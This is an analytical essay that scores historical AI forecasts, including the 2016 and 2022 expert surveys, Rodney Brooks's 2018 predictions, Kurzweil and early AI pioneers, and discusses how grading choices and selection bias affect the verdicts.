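Only a few sets of AI forecasts from the 2010s have published assessments of their accuracy. The largest set comes from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave dates and probabilities for 32 narrow tasks and for human-level AI. Many of the narrow tasks had early dates, so people can already check those forecasts.

### The 2016 survey's first five and a half years

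*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a survey from May and June 2016, which 352 researchers answered, about a fifth of those invited. The 32 tasks ranged from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and each researcher was asked about four of them. As with human-level AI, some respondents gave the dates by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task, and others gave the chance that it could do so within 10, 20 and 50 years.

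Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, scored the median answers of the first group. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Since nobody can observe this directly, Levermore treated a task as feasible at a given date if somebody had publicly done it within the following year. Because of that one-year window, scoring in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, covered forecasts for the first five and a half years.

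The rule counts against the researchers when no lab has tried a task they forecast. For example, they gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years. No AI had done so by 2023, but Levermore thought this was mostly because no lab had seriously tried.

The respondents gave no probability for exactly five and a half years, so Levermore used their probability for the latest date that had passed. For writing simple Python programs, the median answers were a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so the forecast counted as 10%. Forecasts whose 10% date had not yet arrived also counted as 10%.

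| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated, without rounding, that the researchers had expected about nine successes. There were ten. The average Brier score is:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

The first published score was 0.19. Two days later, Levermore changed the verdict on StarCraft 2 from achieved to not achieved, because DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best. Levermore also changed the verdict on explaining a game-playing program's moves to a layperson from not achieved to achieved. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. The score rose entirely because the 10% forecast for the explanation task went from scoring 0.01 to 0.81.

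Changing the verdict on one 10% forecast moves the average score by 0.025. Soon after the cut-off, Levermore accepted that AI could write a high-school history essay worth a high grade, and counting that as well would have raised the score to 0.24. A researcher at AI Impacts doubted that the Python task should count, because respondents had to imagine a system given only a specification and some examples, whereas real models had seen sorting programs in training. If it doesn't count, the score returns to 0.19. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a few arguable verdicts determine whether the researchers did much better than that or only slightly better.

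The rounding hardly affected the score, though Levermore thought it had unfairly penalised the researchers. If we draw straight lines between each task's dates and read off the probability at five and a half years, the score is 0.22.

To test whether the researchers had generally expected progress too early or too late, Levermore simulated forecasts with longer and shorter waiting times. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Applying the stated rounding to the published table gives smaller increases, to 0.24 and 0.25, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers had the overall pace about right.

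A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, and gave every task a 31% chance. That forecaster would also score 0.21. The researchers had some idea of which tasks would be achieved first, but they gave 10% to a group of tasks of which a quarter were achieved, and that error cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

### Was the 2016 panel skilled or lucky?

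Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the same answers using only the year by which the researchers gave each task a 50% chance of being done. Their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six, and only Angry Birds missed its 90% date. Alexander called this accuracy "mind-boggling", particularly for the essay task, which the researchers had expected in 2023.

The split was even partly because the forecasts were scored so soon. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a 50% date in 2026. Six of those had already been achieved and counted as early, while the other nine could not yet count as late.

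Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, using the same questions and mostly new respondents. By Alexander's count, nine tasks happened earlier than the median forecast and none happened later. None could have been late by 2023, since the earliest median was 2024. But eight of the nine also happened before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening, which the early scoring can't explain. Respondents expected it to take until 2027 for AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, when the median forecasts for them had been four to ten years.

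Alexander suspects that people give similar waiting times whenever they are asked, with five to ten years for tasks that sound moderately hard. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved about three years later, half the shift expected if people always gave the same waiting time. Forecasters with this habit will look prescient if AI happens to reach the moderately hard tasks in five to ten years, as it roughly did after 2016. The habit isn't universal, since forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier between 2016 and the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

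### The ten-year answers that fell due in 2026

The respondents who gave chances rather than dates tended to give later forecasts as a result. Their first deadline, ten years after the survey, passed in May and June 2026. Nobody seems to have published a score for these answers, but the AI Impacts page about the survey lists the median chances, and we can already settle about 13 of the 32 tasks.

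| Task | Chance given by mid-2026 | Brier score if achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | 0.09 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | 0.12 |
| Six tasks, including writing simple Python programs and answering easily searched questions | 50% | 0.25 each |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 40% | 0.36 |
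| Explain a game-playing program's moves | 30% | 0.49 |
| Write a high-school history essay worth a high grade | 25% | 0.56 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 5% | 0.90 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 5% | 0.90 |

Levermore had counted the first ten as achieved before the essay appeared in 2023. The survey's forecasts were furthest off for the two mathematical tasks. Respondents who gave dates had given even odds of the Putnam task being achieved within 35 years and the theorems task within 50.

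The Putnam forecast was scored using results from a similar contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard there in 2025, and several AI systems got full marks in July 2026. The 2026 results came a few weeks after the forecast's deadline, but they still count because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the task.

The theorem task is more open to dispute because the AI had to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and also choose which theorems to prove. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) mentions dozens of esoteric theorems that AI proved that summer, and AI has proved much more important results since. Ajeya Cotra's doubt about her own 2026 forecast was whether an AI could write the paper, which doesn't apply here because the survey question was about theorems. A strict judge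 might still object that people chose most of the problems.

The median chances for all 32 tasks add up to about 13, so the researchers expected about 13 successes, and AI has already achieved 13. Any further success would mean that they were too pessimistic overall. The remaining 19 tasks include translating as well as a fluent amateur and reading aloud like a voice actor, and AI has probably achieved some of them. They also include folding laundry, assembling Lego sets and beating people at Angry Birds, where slow progress or lack of interest may prevent success.

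Until somebody settles the remaining 19, a judge can report a range of scores, from 0.22 if they all turn out as well as possible for the researchers to 0.45 if they all turn out as badly as possible. Judging the theorem task as not achieved would lower the best case to 0.19. Even then, the score would not be much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions of January 2018

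On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He has promised to review them every year until 2050. He used three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that the predictions had held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. He thinks most readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic. Here are some of his verdicts, including some that he updated later in 2026:

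| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right. It was large language models, in 2023, though he had no idea what it would be and calls the exact year lucky |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right. The share in 2025 was under 8.5% |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic. ChatGPT achieved only half of it |
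| Paying passengers fly to the edge of space more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | First date right, second too optimistic |
| A driverless taxi service in part of a major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | No earlier than 2032 | Looks done, but isn't what people expected in 2018 |

A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, because it fails only if the event comes early and counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks's lists contain about 36 such dates, against ten "by" dates and six events that he did not expect in his lifetime. In 2018 he wrote that motorway lanes where driverless cars communicate and travel close together would appear no earlier than 2024. The forecast is correct, although at the start of 2024 nobody was planning to build such a lane. If "no earlier than" means a chance of at most 10% before the date, the forecast scores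 between 0 and 0.01 when the event doesn't happen by then, so a long list of successes is weak evidence of skill.

Brooks's dates are more informative when compared with those of his rivals. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true. Brooks was clearly right in his disagreement with those executives, though he chose the list and decides what counts as self-driving.

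That decision matters most for the driverless taxi. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering rides without a driver in San Francisco well before 2032. In January 2025 Brooks added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted event but differ from what companies had promised. Remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and Brooks argues that people in 2018 understood "driverless" to exclude this.

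His evidence is good. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars needed staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. He also notes that Waymo chooses where to pick him up, so the pick-up points are not really arbitrary. But his 2018 wording doesn't mention remote staff, and he created the category seven years later, when the service already existed. A panel that read only the 2018 sentence might well decide he was wrong by about eight years.

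In the middle of 2026 he settled seven more predictions early, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). Three had dates in 2028, three in 2027 and one in 2026:

- Driverless taxis will not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027.
- No major city will ban human drivers from a large area before 2027.
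- Electric cars will not reach 30% of US sales before 2027.
- Robots will not give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028.
- Robots will not carry parcels from the van to inside the front door before 2028.
- Regular paid flights into orbit will not start before 2027.
- Sub-orbital tourist flights will not run more than once a week by the end of 2026, so his "by" date was too optimistic.

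For the first of these he relaxed his definition to allow taxis with remote staff, which made the test harder for him, and he still expects to be right. All seven verdicts are probably correct, but an early verdict is a new forecast with a very high probability, and six of these seven go in his favour. He also presents both spaceflight verdicts as showing that he was correct, but says a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic about the sub-orbital flights.

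Brooks grades his own forecasts, which is an obvious weakness. But he has left the 2018 wording unchanged and explains each verdict, so a critic can redo the work, and he admits mistakes. An outside grader would mainly need to settle on one definition of "driverless" and count the "no earlier than" forecasts separately from the "by" forecasts.

### Older futurists and their graders

Forecasters' grades for their own predictions can differ widely from other people's. In a 1999 book, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009, and he later judged 86% of them correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to judge them too, and they counted fewer than half as true. Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged only about a quarter true.

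Counting true predictions also gives an obvious forecast the same credit as a daring one. Arb, a research consultancy, scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, marking each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Someone who makes only safe predictions can score well on correctness and badly on difficulty. But graders choose the difficulty mark after the event, when, as Tetlock and Mellers warned, almost any question looks easy.

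The best-known failed AI forecasts come from the field's first decades. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources to see whether past hype is a reason to discount present forecasts. He found over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but thought people commonly exaggerate it.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face contact. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

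Some early forecasts were wrong. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be built before the end of the century. That phrase implies a probability between 50% and 100%. No such machine was built, so the forecast's Brier score is between 0.25 and 1. Good had guessed 1978 in 1962, and by 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years.

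In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly three in five were too early. The 42% who were right are rarely quoted. The organisers didn't ask for probabilities, so nobody can score the forecasts.

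Muehlhauser's main warning is that the surviving forecasts may be unrepresentative. Of the 65 published predictions he studied, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI gathered the predictions and may have missed those from other communities. Most early AI papers made no forecast, so few quotable predictions exist from researchers who expected slow progress.

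The same caution applies to the claim that AGI is always two decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that experts tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast. The collected forecasts do show this pattern, but it may partly reflect who tends to publish dates.

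### What governments said

In October 2016, a White House committee published a report on preparing for the future of AI. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. If "decades" means at least 20 years, the forecast is still open and will be wrong only if general AI arrives before October 2036.

In a survey that Grace and colleagues had run a few months earlier, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, which agrees with the committee. It also gave a 10% chance that this would happen within nine years, by 2025, which the word "consensus" left out. An official who read only the report could reasonably have concluded that nothing needed preparing before the 2030s.

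The report gave a central estimate but no probability that AGI would arrive much earlier, which is a fault even though AGI did not arrive by 2025. The Finnish report of 2017 had the opposite fault. It gave a "significant chance" within a century, so hardly any result before 2117 could count against it.

Earlier officials erred in both directions. Muehlhauser quotes a 1960 paper in which the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a study group for the US Air Force expected machines to do much military thinking by themselves by about 1980. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that useful machine translation of scientific texts was not "in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. That forecast was right for many years, but "immediate" sets no date, and cancelling the funding may have helped make it true.

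### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

The answer depends a great deal on who chose the forecasts.

| Record | Who chose the forecasts | Which way the errors ran |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, first five and a half years | The survey's designers, in advance | About the right number of successes |
| 2016 survey, ten-year answers | The survey's designers, in advance | Too slow if any more tasks count as done |
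| 2022 survey | The same designers, in advance | Much too slow |
| Brooks, 2018 | Brooks, in advance | A little too fast, by his own account |
| Archive of failed forecasts | Its editors, afterwards | Too fast |
| Ledger of "loudest" forecasts | Its editors, mostly afterwards | Four of five too fast |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes forecasts that failed and forecasts that are still open, but not forecasts that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. It lists the Minsky quotation from *Life* as a failure but omits that he disowned it. Minsky also wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". The editors had to choose a deadline for this forecast and picked 1997, thirty years after he wrote it.

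The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts successes, but it covers the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 its editors had settled five predictions and judged one correct, that of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Such predictions tend to be bold and have short deadlines, so most are likely to fail even if forecasters in general are too cautious.

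One of the ledger's four failures, listed as "Radiologists obsolete", is from the 2010s. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, so the advice was bad. But the five-year forecast was about how well machines would read scans compared with people, and judging it would take medical studies rather than employment figures.

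Even within one survey, accurate examples can support opposite conclusions. Someone could cite Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry as evidence that AI researchers hype their field, or Python, the Putnam and theorems as evidence that they failed to foresee its progress. Levermore avoided this problem by scoring every question.

The grader's choices usually matter less than which forecasts are selected, but they can still change a verdict. The survey's score ranges from 0.19 to 0.24 depending on how a few arguable tasks are graded, a large difference given that the baseline is 0.25. Kurzweil's success rate halved when a different judge graded his predictions.

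The records agree better when we separate the forecasts by subject. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers had forecast at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Brooks's successful predictions are nearly all about cars, robots and rockets, but even in these fields he was too optimistic about how soon help for the elderly and home delivery would arrive. So how optimistic a forecaster appears depends partly on whether the forecasts are more about robotics or language.

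More recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd also graded his own forecast and judged it too slow.

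In April and May 2026, experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about 3 hours 24 minutes. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

But some forecasts still overestimate progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents to a forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, which was too high. *AI 2027* had also overestimated progress on that test. Both groups of forecasters generally expected fast progress, and they were predicting a test score, which can level off while models keep getting more useful in real work.
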